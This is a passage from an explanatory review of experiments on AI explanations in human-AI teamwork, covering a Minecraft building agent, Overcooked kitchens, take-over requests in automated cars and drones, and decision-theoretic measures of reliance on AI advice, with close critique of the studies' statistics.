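Time pressure also didn't affect everyone in the same way. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split people who got a random mix of assistance by how often they over-relied on the AI. On hard puzzles, those who over-relied more scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way but took longer when they had to answer first.

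## Time to finish a joint task in Minecraft

In the fact-checking and X-ray experiments, the AI gave an answer and a person decided what to do with it. An AI can also act alongside a person, as a warehouse robot does. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations in this kind of teamwork by measuring how long one person and one AI agent took to build a house together in the video game Minecraft.

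### How joint action differs from taking advice

Combined accuracy suits advice-taking because each case has a piece of advice and a correct answer, but building a house involves neither. If the house needs more stone, mining some is a good move when the agent is chopping wood, but a waste of time when the agent is already bringing stone back. The value of each action depends on what the partner does, and several ways of dividing the work may be equally good.

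Researchers can still score the outcome, but completion time depends on the person's skill, the agent's skill and how well they coordinate. A fast player may finish early while ignoring the agent. The test for complementary performance, which requires the pair to beat each member working alone, also becomes easier to pass. The agent in this experiment can't build and would never finish the house alone, so the pair only has to beat the person.

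### The agent and its explanations

The house has four levels and nearly 90 parts, including planks, stone blocks, stairs and doors. The agent chops wood, mines stone and crafts planks, sticks and tools, then leaves spare materials in a shared chest. The person does all the building and can also gather materials. The person and the agent can't chat, but the person always sees the agent's view of the game on a second display.

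Two small decision trees, which are flow charts of simple conditions, control the agent. One infers what the person is doing, such as building or chopping, and the other uses this to choose the agent's next action. Paleja and colleagues wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot study with 30 people to make the agent highly collaborative. They compared three conditions:

- no explanation, only the view of the agent's screen;
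- a *status explanation*, a short phrase such as "Mine Andesite Stone";
- a *decision-tree explanation*, which showed the tree with the active branch highlighted.

*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) distinguishes telling people what a robot is doing from telling them why. The status phrase mostly tells people what the agent is doing. Only the tree gives the agent's full reasons, so a benefit from the phrase is weak evidence that giving reasons helps.

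### What people understood while watching

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of gameplay in each condition. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game and asked multiple-choice questions about it. This method measures *situation awareness*, a person's knowledge of what is happening around them, which also matters in research on driving. It has three levels:

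| Level | Example of a question | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the robot doing now? | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Does the robot consider how much wood is in the chest? | Better with the phrase (p < 0.05) and the tree (p < 0.001) |
| Projection | What will the robot do next? | Better with the tree (p < 0.05) |

The comprehension result partly reflects memory, because the tree displays the facts that the agent considers. The projection result is better evidence of understanding, since people had to work out an action that the agent hadn't yet taken. But these participants were only watching, and someone who is busy building may not have time to study a decision tree.

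### Build times of novices and experts

For the second experiment, Paleja and colleagues recruited 30 people aged 18 to 23 who had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Participants built the house alone, then three more times with the agent, once in each condition, in random order. The researchers told them they were playing with three different agents, but the agent's program was the same each time. Half the participants saw explanations of only the agent's choice of action, and the other half also saw what the agent had inferred about them.

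The solo build provides a person-alone baseline, but everyone did it first, so practice could explain some of any later improvement with the agent.

People who finished faster alone also finished faster with the agent (p < 0.001), so the team's time depended heavily on the person's own skill. The solo times formed two clusters, and Paleja and colleagues called the 17 people in the faster cluster "experts" and the 13 in the slower one "novices".

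Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the decision tree. The tree didn't help them. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without, and slower when the explanations included the agent's inference about them than when they didn't (both p < 0.05).

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what the agent would do, so the explanations took up their attention and gave them little new information. The slower times with more information are consistent with this account. Workload ratings in the paper's supplement did not differ significantly between conditions, but this is only weak evidence against the account because the analysis combined experts and novices.

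The researchers divided participants by solo times recorded before any explanations were shown, so the explanations can't have affected who counted as an expert. But they chose the division after seeing the clusters, which makes a chance finding more likely. The result for experts was barely significant (p is about 0.04, calculated from the test statistic). It also combined both kinds of explanation, so it doesn't establish that experts were slowed down by the phrase that helped novices. The order of the conditions may also have mattered, because 13 novices can't be spread evenly over six orders. The paper's text gives no average build times, so it is hard to judge whether the differences would matter in practice.

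### How an average hides opposite effects

Suppose an explanation cuts novices' build time from 30 minutes to 26 and raises experts' time from 18 minutes to 21. If $q$ is the share of novices in the study, the average change in minutes is

$$-4q + 3(1-q)$$

These invented times give three different results, depending on who takes part:

| Participants | Average without explanation | Average with explanation | Apparent result |
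|---|---|---|---|
| 20 novices, 10 experts | 26.0 min | 24.3 min | Benefit |
| 13 novices, 17 experts | 23.2 min | 23.2 min | No effect |
| 10 novices, 20 experts | 22.0 min | 22.7 min | Harm |

With the same mix of players as in the Minecraft experiment, the average would change by only two seconds, even though every participant's time changed by at least three minutes. A designer who saw only the average would drop the explanation, although it would be better to show it to novices and let experts turn it off.

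To detect such a pattern, researchers need to measure skill before the experiment, decide in advance how to use that measure, and test whether the effect of explanations differs between skill levels. That test requires many more participants than a test of the average effect.

### Text and speech in a cooking game

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested short status messages in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by serving soup. The agent used a design from *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) and had learned to play by trial and error instead of following hand-written rules. Each session lasted 80 seconds, so the study measured the team's score instead of its completion time.

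The agent announced its next step with phrases like "Now I'll" followed by the task, at most once every six seconds. Of the 38 participants, 14 got no messages, 14 saw them as text and 10 heard them as speech. Each person played four sessions.

Teams averaged 125 points without messages and 114 with them (p = 0.136). A soup is worth 20 points, so the difference is about half a soup. The margin of error is about 14 points, so the messages could have lowered a team's score by more than one soup, but are unlikely to have raised it by even a quarter of a soup.

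Scores rose by 9.3 points per session with messages and 4.6 without (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But if the reported scores are averages over the four sessions, these trends imply that teams with messages were about 18 points behind in the first session and 4 behind in the last. Their faster improvement would then be mainly catching up from a worse start. Only a longer experiment could show whether they would overtake the teams without messages.

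Most participants were experienced gamers, so the lower scores are consistent with the Minecraft result for experts. They don't confirm it, because the difference was not significant and the study had no novice group for comparison.

People who heard the messages felt less of a bond with the agent (3.2 on a seven-point scale) than people who read them (4.3) or got none (4.7). Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the weaker bond to the agent announcing one task and then doing another, which happened because it chose its task again at every step of the game. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment. In the Minecraft experiment, by contrast, people rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when it came with a decision tree, although neither group built faster with the tree.

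### Who did the work

Two teams can finish a task in the same time while dividing the work very differently. In an Overcooked experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the AI, with no observable change in the team's performance. An explanation could similarly shift work from one partner to the other without affecting completion time.

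Some researchers try to limit or remove the agent's share of the score. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) used a version of Overcooked in which both players move simultaneously, so that the AI's superhuman speed doesn't dominate the result. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) subtracted a standard completion time from the total to isolate the time spent on human intervention. Subtraction wouldn't work for the Minecraft task, because it requires the agent's share of the time to stay the same whatever the person does, and the Minecraft agent chooses its actions according to what the person is doing.

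Other measures describe how the partners spend their time. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) expresses four of them as percentages of the total task time:

- *human idle time*, when the person is inactive;
- *robot idle time*, when the robot is inactive;
- *concurrent activity*, when both are active;
- *functional delay*, the gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's.

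These percentages can reveal that a person spends a quarter of the task waiting for stone, but they don't measure whether the work is useful. If two cooks each fetch a dish for the same soup, both are fully active but one is wasting time. Researchers have to measure duplicated work separately, for example by counting the materials left in the chest when a Minecraft house is finished.

An agent can also reduce duplication without explanations, by predicting what its human partner will do. The agent in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) does this. If it expects the person to deliver a soup, it can start on the next pot. Teams with this agent scored higher on average than teams with versions that made less use of predictions. This kind of agent is a demanding alternative for explanations to beat because its partners didn't have to read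 anything.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measures coordination by counting useful handovers. A handover occurs when one player's action makes the other's possible, such as putting an onion on a counter for the other to pick up. It is useful if the onion ends up in a served soup and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

In one study, 36 people played Overcooked with four AI agents, none of which gave explanations. In a kitchen where neither player could make soup alone, the team's score was strongly correlated with useful handovers (0.81), partly because every soup there required handovers. In a kitchen where each player could work alone, the correlation was only 0.19. People still tried to coordinate in that kitchen, but the agents failed to respond to between 70% and 98% of their attempts, which researchers could not have seen from the scores alone.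 Few handovers aren't necessarily a fault, though, since working separately may be just as fast.

### Understanding and failures

Questions about situation awareness can show whether a person understands the agent, but interrupting a timed task to ask them may slow it down. Paleja and colleagues therefore asked these questions only in the first experiment, so they can't show that novices built faster with the status phrase because they understood the agent better.

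*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found that people with greater situation awareness performed better in the virtual version of the task, while trust and workload were not significantly associated with performance. Only 14 people did this version, and the study didn't test explanations. Skilled players may both notice more and perform better, so the correlation doesn't show that raising awareness would improve performance.

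Completion time is also weak evidence of how a team would cope with a changed task or a failing agent. Participants in the Minecraft experiment built the same house every time, with an agent designed to be helpful. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* warns that people may become less able to detect and respond to failures as AI teammates become more autonomous. When nothing goes wrong, a person who stops monitoring the agent gets a better score because they save time.

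Researchers could change the plan of the house halfway through, or make the agent stop delivering stone without warning, and record how long the person takes to notice and how much the problem delays the house. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) measures reaction time to changes in the situation. The decision tree might do better in this kind of test than it did in the timed builds, because it helped people predict what the agent would do next, and that matters more when the agent behaves unexpectedly.

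## Taking over control from automated cars and drones

The Minecraft agent was reliable, so its human partners never had to take over from it, but drivers of automated cars may have to do so at short notice. In *conditionally automated driving*, the car drives itself and the person in the driver's seat can read or watch a video, but must take control when the car issues a *take-over request*. An explanation such as "Obstacle ahead" might help the driver decide what to do, but the car keeps moving towards the obstacle while the driver listens.

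### From the request to stable control

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on take-overs. A take-over starts when the car detects a situation it can't handle, such as a crash blocking the lane, and signals the driver to take control. The driver stops what they are doing, looks at the road, works out what is wrong, and begins to steer or brake. The driver then completes a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes, and settles back into normal driving.

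The *time budget* is the time between the request and the moment when the car would reach the problem if it kept its speed and lane:

$$\text{time budget} = \frac{\text{distance to the problem}}{\text{speed}}$$

At 120 km/h, a budget of seven seconds means that the car must issue the request about 233 metres before the obstacle.

An international standard defines *take-over time* as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count from the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others, including Liang and colleagues, count from the first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. A driver who grabs the wheel after 1.5 seconds and steers after 3 seconds has a take-over time of 1.5 seconds under the first definition and 3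 seconds under the second.

Neither definition captures the return to stable control, which can take much longer. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, cite an experiment in which drivers needed about 40 seconds. Researchers therefore combine measures of time with measures of quality:

| Measure | What it records | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the road | When the driver looks up | Drivers can look without understanding |
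| Hands on the wheel | When the driver is ready to steer | It is partly a reflex and varies little between situations |
| First braking or steering | When the driver starts to act | The action may be wrong or too strong |
| Lane position | How well the driver keeps the car in its lane | A sensible swerve also moves the car |
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to hitting something | Hard braking can improve it |
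| Crashes | Whether the take-over failed completely | They may be too rare to compare in a small study |

*Time to collision* is the distance to the vehicle or obstacle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 30 metres behind a truck and gaining on it by 10 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds.

### Why a faster take-over can be worse

Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over at 120 km/h. According to Wiehr and colleagues, the drivers given five seconds reacted and decided faster, but the quality of their take-overs was worse.

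The review by Liang and colleagues gives the average take-over times, along with those from later experiments by Dogan, Shahini and Wu and their colleagues. Subtracting them from the budgets gives the time that drivers had left for the manoeuvre:

| Experiment | Time budget | Average take-over time | Time left (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
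| Dogan and colleagues | 4 s | 2.28 s | 1.72 s |
| | 8 s | 2.80 s | 5.20 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
| | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

When Gold and colleagues gave drivers two more seconds, the drivers took 0.8 seconds longer to act and had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre, or 40 metres of road at 120 km/h. In all four experiments, drivers took over fastest with the shortest time budget, but it also left them the least time to avoid the obstacle, and none of the four teams recommended it.

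The same reasoning applies to explanations. If a spoken reason delays the first steering movement by half a second but helps the driver choose the right lane, it makes the take-over slower but safer. This is the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as in the fact-checking studies, except that the driver can't exceed the time budget, so listening leaves less time for the manoeuvre.

Measures of take-over quality can also conflict. The review notes that some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good take-over, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. A driver who brakes hard keeps well clear of the obstacle but may be hit from behind. A study that reports minimum time to collision should therefore also report how hard drivers braked.

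Liang and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future experiments, that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak, and then slowly decline. Past the peak, they expect safety to stay high but the take-over to become inefficient, which can make it a worse experience for the driver. They also cite Huang and Pitts (2022), who warn that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they decide not to respond. In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budgets left an average of 6.00 seconds after that. An older review of 25 studies of urgent take-overs, which Wiehr and colleagues cite, found an average budget of 6.37 seconds and an average reaction time of 2.96 seconds.

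These averages reveal little about the slowest drivers, who are most at risk, because take-over times are skewed in the same way as response times in fact-checking. If drivers take three seconds on average but one in 50 needs more than seven, a seven-second time budget would be too short in 2% of take-overs. An explanation that helped only those drivers would barely change the average, so researchers should also report how long the slowest 5% took.

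### Situation awareness and drivers' ratings

Explanations in take-over requests are meant to restore drivers' situation awareness, which the Minecraft study tested by interrupting the game with questions. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested how closely awareness is related to performance. In a simulator, 57 drivers took over nine times each, with seven seconds to steer round a crash. The researchers analysed 466 of these take-overs and kept three groups of measures apart:

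- *reaction times*, such as the time to the first look at the road and to the first deliberate action;
- *objective quality*, consisting of the minimum time to collision, the sharpest steering, and the strongest acceleration and braking;
- *subjective quality*, meaning whether drivers felt they had enough time, worried about an accident, and were satisfied with their performance.

The researchers built statistical models that predicted each measure from the driver's age, experience and driving style, then added other information to see whether the predictions improved. Adding situation awareness reduced the error by about 9% for pressing the button that switched to manual driving, by 10% for the first look at the road, and by only 6% for the first deliberate action. Adding *spare capacity*, which is how able drivers feel minus how demanding they find the task, reduced the error for the first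 deliberate action by 12%. Once a model included spare capacity, adding situation awareness made no significant difference to how well it predicted take-over time.

An explanation that makes drivers more aware of the situation may therefore get them to look up sooner without making it much easier to decide what to do. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment didn't test explanations. Drivers also rated their awareness and capacity after each take-over, when they already knew how it had gone.

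The quality ratings have a further weakness. Every driver had seven seconds, but they disagreed about whether this was enough time. Models using only personal characteristics predicted their answers about as well as models that also included awareness or spare capacity. In a small study comparing two messages on this rating, a difference between the groups might therefore come from the drivers rather than the messages.

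### Messages about automatic braking

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the best-known experiments on explanations in cars. Participants drove a simulated car themselves, and the car took control only to brake in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian stepped into the road. The experiment did not test take-overs, so the researchers measured how safely people drove instead of take-over time.

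The participants were 64 students, divided among four conditions. About one second before the car braked, they heard one of these:

- no message;
- a "how" message, "Car is braking";
- a "why" message, "Obstacle ahead";
- both together, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

Participants drove a 12-kilometre course through city streets, suburbs and highway for about half an hour. The researchers recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and *road-edge excursions*, in which the car ran over the edge of the road.

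Only the number of excursions differed significantly. People who heard only the "how" message averaged 2.81, and people who heard both messages averaged 1.06. With about 16 people per group, the margin of error on this difference of 1.75 is about one excursion. Among people who didn't hear the "how" message, the "why" message made no difference.

Adding a reason to "Car is braking" therefore seems to have helped. This doesn't show that the full message is better than no message, which is the comparison that would measure the explanation effect. Koo and colleagues report no direct test between those two groups, and their text includes no average for the group without messages. Part of the gap between 2.81 and 1.06 could come from the "how" message making people drive worse.

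Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" led drivers to feel that the car was responsible for safety, so they became passive and steered less carefully. However, they didn't ask drivers how responsible they felt, and they don't report whether the excursions happened near the braking events. If most happened minutes later, on an empty stretch of road, passivity during the emergency would be a poor explanation.

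The full message led to the safest driving but made drivers feel worst. As in the experiments with pictures of food, people did not prefer the explanation that helped them perform best. Koo and colleagues recommend the full message for critical situations and the "why" message, which drivers preferred, for the rest.

The results on feelings are hard to interpret. In the paper, a higher emotion score means more positive feelings, yet the group it describes as feeling worst has the higher average (15.57 against 11.75). The researchers may have reported the scores before reversing them. They also give a p-value below 0.001, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.018. The effect may well be real, but it is weaker than the paper suggests.

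### The risk of testing six outcomes

A result is conventionally significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If a message has no effect at all, a single test still has a 5% chance of producing such a result. Koo and colleagues tested six measures of driving. If the six were independent and the messages had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$$

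The risk of a false alarm may have been higher, because with two kinds of message, researchers can test three effects on each measure: the effect of the "how" message, the effect of the "why" message, and whether either changes the effect of the other. That would make 18 tests, with about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm.

A simple remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0083 for six tests. Koo and colleagues report p < 0.01 for the excursions, but their test statistic (F = 6.92, with 1 and 60 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011. The result is significant as a single test but narrowly misses significance after the correction.

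The messages may still have had an effect, even though the result failed the corrected test. The Bonferroni correction is strict, especially when outcomes are related, as they would be if reckless drivers both speed and run off the road. Koo and colleagues had also predicted that the full message would improve driving, but not that it would improve steering in particular. For a system that brakes, fewer collisions would have been the more obvious improvement to expect.

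The five other measures leave open whether the messages helped or did harm in other ways. Sixteen drivers may have too few collisions in half an hour to compare. The paper gives no averages for these measures, so we can't check whether they differed in the same direction as the excursions. If drivers with the full message also had fewer collisions and missed fewer stop signs, the case for that message would be stronger, even if the differences weren't significant.

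Take-over research has no agreed standard for measuring how well a take-over went, and the review by Liang and colleagues lists 38 indicators. A team that tested an ineffective message on 38 independent indicators would have an 86% chance of finding at least one difference significant at the 5% level. Researchers can avoid this by naming one main outcome before they collect data and reporting all the others, whatever the results. They can also combine several measures into one score, as Liang and colleagues suggest, but they must fix the weights in advance so that they can't choose ones that favour their message.

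### Explaining a drone's request

In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024) put explanations into the take-over request. They showed 400 people online videos from the camera of a simulated drone that flew itself until it got into trouble. Icons around the picture showed information such as altitude, wind speed and battery level. A beep announced the request, and the video ended ten seconds later. Participants then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as going up, turning left or landing.

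In one scenario, strong wind at high altitude made the drone unstable. The solution was to descend out of the wind, but someone who looked only at the camera image might have climbed to avoid a mountain.

Each participant saw ten scenarios with one kind of request. One group heard only beeps, which was the unexplained-AI condition. A second group also saw the relevant icons highlighted in yellow, and a third saw the highlighted icons and heard a sentence such as "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude."

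The researchers found that results varied widely between scenarios. They removed seven of the 20 and ran their significance tests on the other 13:

| Request | All 20 scenarios | 13 scenarios kept | 7 scenarios removed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% correct | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Highlighted icons | 51.3% | 56.9% | 41.0% |
| Highlighted icons and spoken sentence | 57.3% | 67.6% | 38.2% |

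In the 13 scenarios, people given both the spoken sentence and highlighted icons were significantly more accurate than people given only beeps (by 18.9 points) and people given only highlighted icons (by 10.8 points). Over all 20 scenarios, they were 8.6 points more accurate than people given only beeps, but the paper reports no significance test for this difference.

In the seven scenarios that the selection removed (last column), people did about 10 points *worse* with the full explanation than with beeps. This calculation assumes that every scenario had the same number of answers and that the published accuracy for beeps is correct. However, that accuracy is identical for all 20 scenarios and for the 13 that remained, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

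In five of the removed scenarios, the drone had a broken camera or propeller and an obstacle in its path. Many participants noticed the damage and chose to land, even though an icon that the request hadn't highlighted or mentioned showed that landing was impossible there. Gundappa and colleagues argue that the explanation still drew attention to the problem, which is what they wanted to test. This is a reasonable test of communication, but a person who understands that the propeller is broken and then picks an impossible landing has not taken over successfully, so the result for all 20 scenarios is the better estimate of performance. The failures also suggest that requests should highlight the icons that matter for the solution as well as those that describe the problem, as the researchers themselves propose.

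### Message length and response time

Gundappa and colleagues also tried a shorter message, "Strong wind! High altitude!", which took 2.1 seconds to say, compared with 3.2 for full sentences. People didn't respond any faster to it and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy wasn't significant (p = 0.068).

The design made it hard for the shorter message to save time. Response timing started when the video ended, ten seconds after the beep, whichever message people heard. Someone who understood the short message immediately still had to wait for the video to end, so the test could only detect whether the extra second of silence helped people choose faster afterwards. A shorter message might save more time in a car, because the driver can act as soon as they understand it.

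Another version highlighted each icon only when the voice mentioned it, which the researchers expected to make the information easier to take in. Responses were slower on average instead. The paper's abstract says that response times increased, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.063). Icons that lit up later were also highlighted for less time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of duration.

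Participants took about three seconds on average to respond, whether they got beeps, highlighted icons or the full explanation. Gundappa and colleagues conclude that five seconds might be enough instead of seven. This doesn't mean that a drone pilot could take over five seconds after an alarm, because participants had already had ten seconds to study the situation and so answered about 13 seconds after the first beep. They were also watching the video throughout, with no other task, and only had to click a button. Choosing from a list is a proxy task for flying the drone and doesn't test the skill needed to carry out the choice.

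### Explanations before or during the take-over

Koo and colleagues gave their messages one second before the car acted. Wiehr and colleagues tested whether drivers prefer to hear the reason much earlier. They had 23 people play a game on a tablet in a simulated car, then take over shortly before a construction zone while another vehicle behaved dangerously. A beep told them to take over 15 seconds before the zone. Each person experienced four versions:

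| Version | 30 seconds before the zone | 15 seconds before the zone | Average rank (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification only | – | Beep | 3.61 |
| Explanation | – | Beep and reason | 2.83 |
| Advance notice | Warning that a request is coming | Beep | 1.87 |
| Advance notice and explanation | Warning and reason | Beep | 1.70 |

Thirteen of the 23 participants ranked the combined version first, but the pairwise comparisons suggest that the early warning mattered more than the explanation. Both versions with advance notice ranked significantly higher than both versions without it. Adding a reason to the advance notice made no significant difference to the ranking (p = 0.648), and neither did adding a reason to the beep after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

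One participant said the explanation after the beep was so distracting that they forgot to take over. The study reports no take-over times, steering or crashes, so it can't show how often this happened or whether any version was safer. Trust didn't differ significantly between versions, and the only difference in workload was that people felt more time pressure with the beep alone. The pandemic stopped the study at 23 of the planned 48 participants, so it could have missed moderate differences.

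Other experiments did measure behaviour, and Gundappa and colleagues describe two of them. In a 2015 study by Walch and colleagues, drivers grabbed the wheel significantly later when they got an explanation at the same time as the takeover request. In a 2018 study by Borojeni and colleagues, early information about a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses and longer times to collision. Together, these results favour giving information early. But telling drivers which manoeuvre to make is advice, and it might help even if the car gave no reason.

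*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) describes another experiment on actual take-over requests, by Du and colleagues in 2021. It compared explanations of *why* the car was asking the driver to take over with information about *what* the car would do next. The "what" information, alone or with the reason, made the system seem easier to use and more useful. The paper says this could lead to better take-overs, but a rating of usefulness doesn't establish that.

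In their own experiment, 340 people watched six short videos of an automated car doing something unexpected, such as stopping abruptly. One group got no explanation. The others got one of three amounts of information:

- what the car had detected, such as "Running pedestrian detected";
- the same, plus what it meant, such as that the pedestrian intended to cross;
- all of this, plus what might happen next, such as a 90% risk of hitting the pedestrian.

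The researchers paused each video and asked three questions about the traffic. People who saw an explanation answered more questions correctly than people who didn't, but scores did not differ significantly between the three amounts of information. Some of the gain may have come from reading the answer on the screen, since someone who has just read "Running pedestrian detected" can say which road user is ahead without looking at the road.

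People who learned what the car had detected and what that meant trusted the car most, but they also reported a higher workload than people without explanations. The experiment supports claims about awareness and trust, but not about safer take-overs, because participants could not brake or steer.

### From the simulator to the road

Researchers use simulators because they can put every driver in the same emergency without hurting anyone, but take-over times on real roads can be quite different. In the review by Liang and colleagues, take-over times average 2.72 seconds across a collection of published studies and 1.14 seconds across 1,143 take-overs reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Simulators themselves may not explain the gap, because the manufacturers' drivers may have been trained staff who were watching the road, whereas participants in simulators are often playing a game when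 the request comes.

In a simulator experiment in *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres when a pedestrian appeared than when a crash blocked the road. The type of hazard affected their driving more than whether they were holding a conversation or doing a memory task. A message that helps drivers avoid a stationary obstacle may therefore help little when a pedestrian crosses their path, even in the same simulator.

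The largest recent road dataset has a different limitation for research on explanations, because drivers often took over without a request, which leaves no take-over time in the usual sense. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 take-overs by 364 drivers of cars with *Level 2* automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. These drivers often take over because they don't like what the car is doing. The researchers studied 6,206 cases in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off.

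Wang and Zhou instead measured the gap to the vehicle ahead before and after the switch to manual control. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on another vehicle when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Manual control did not necessarily cause the danger, since drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and brakes need time to work. But a simulator study that stops recording when the driver first touches the pedal would miss the most dangerous moment.

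The road data contain no comparison of explanations, so they can't confirm or contradict the results of Koo or Gundappa and their colleagues. A road experiment would have to assign messages at random, as the simulator studies did, and record several seconds of driving after each take-over. In Level 2 cars, the messages would also have to come while the car was still in control and state what it had or hadn't detected, because an explanation attached to a take-over request is no use to a driver who has already started braking.

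## How much improvement a task allows

If an explanation raises accuracy by one point, that gain is small when people could have gained ten points and large when they could have gained only two. Researchers therefore need to estimate how well anyone could have done with the same information. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate this limit using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, and compare people's performance with it.

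### Calculating the best possible score

Researchers first have to define the decision, the payoff for each outcome, and the information available to the person deciding. Suppose a person and an AI each judge from photographs whether 1,000 machine parts are defective. A correct decision earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. Some photographs are blurred, and the person copes with these better than the AI does:

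| | Parts | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the same answer | 700 | 600 | 600 |
| Answers differ, sharp photograph | 220 | 180 | 40 |
| Answers differ, blurred photograph | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 700 |

The AI alone scores 80% and the person alone 70%. The higher score, 80%, is the *rational baseline*, the best anyone can do by always following the AI or always following the person.

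An ideal decision-maker knows how often the AI and the person are right on each type of photograph, but not the answer for any particular part. They would follow the AI on sharp photographs and the person on blurred ones, and get 600 + 180 + 60 = 840 parts right. This score of 84% is the *rational benchmark*. In general, if $v$ is the information about a case and $a$ is an action, the benchmark is

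$$R = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{payoff of } a \mid v\big]\Big]$$

For each $v$, the ideal decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Averaging those payoffs over all cases gives $R$.

If people score 80% with the AI's answer alone and 81% with an explanation, the explanation has closed a quarter of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark:

$$\frac{81 - 80}{84 - 80} = 25\%$$

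If people were no better than the AI on blurred photographs, the ideal decision-maker would always copy the AI and the benchmark would be 80%. No explanation could then produce complementary performance, but an explanation could still help people who had been scoring 75%.

Someone with hindsight would pick the right answer in all 300 disagreements and score 90%. Researchers implicitly use this standard when they treat every accepted wrong recommendation as over-reliance. By this standard, even the ideal decision-maker over-relies on the AI, because following it on sharp photographs means accepting 40 wrong answers that nobody could have identified from the information available.

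Guo and colleagues describe the benchmark as an upper limit on what participants can achieve. This is true only if people choose between their own first answer and the AI's. In the example, the person and the AI are both wrong about 100 parts. The ideal decision-maker can't correct these, but a real person might if an absurd explanation made them look at the photograph again.

### Following the AI too often or on the wrong cases

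People can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong cases. To separate these errors, Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The ideal decision-maker follows it in 220 of the 300 disagreements, or 73%. Here, over-reliance means a reliance level above the ideal decision-maker's, and under-reliance means one below it.

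Suppose participants overrule the AI only 40 times, so their reliance level is 87%. They are right 25 times and wrong 15 times, which brings their total to 810. If all 40 cases had been blurred photographs, they would have been right about 30 times and wrong about 10, for a total of 820.

| | Correct decisions | Shortfall from the row below |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 810 | 10 (discrimination loss) |
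| Same reliance level, best choice of cases | 820 | 20 (reliance loss) |
| Ideal decision-maker | 840 | – |

*Discrimination loss* is the performance lost by failing to tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice, and *reliance loss* is the performance lost by following the AI too much or too little. Discrimination loss is 25% of the 40-decision gap between the baseline and the benchmark, and reliance loss is 50%.

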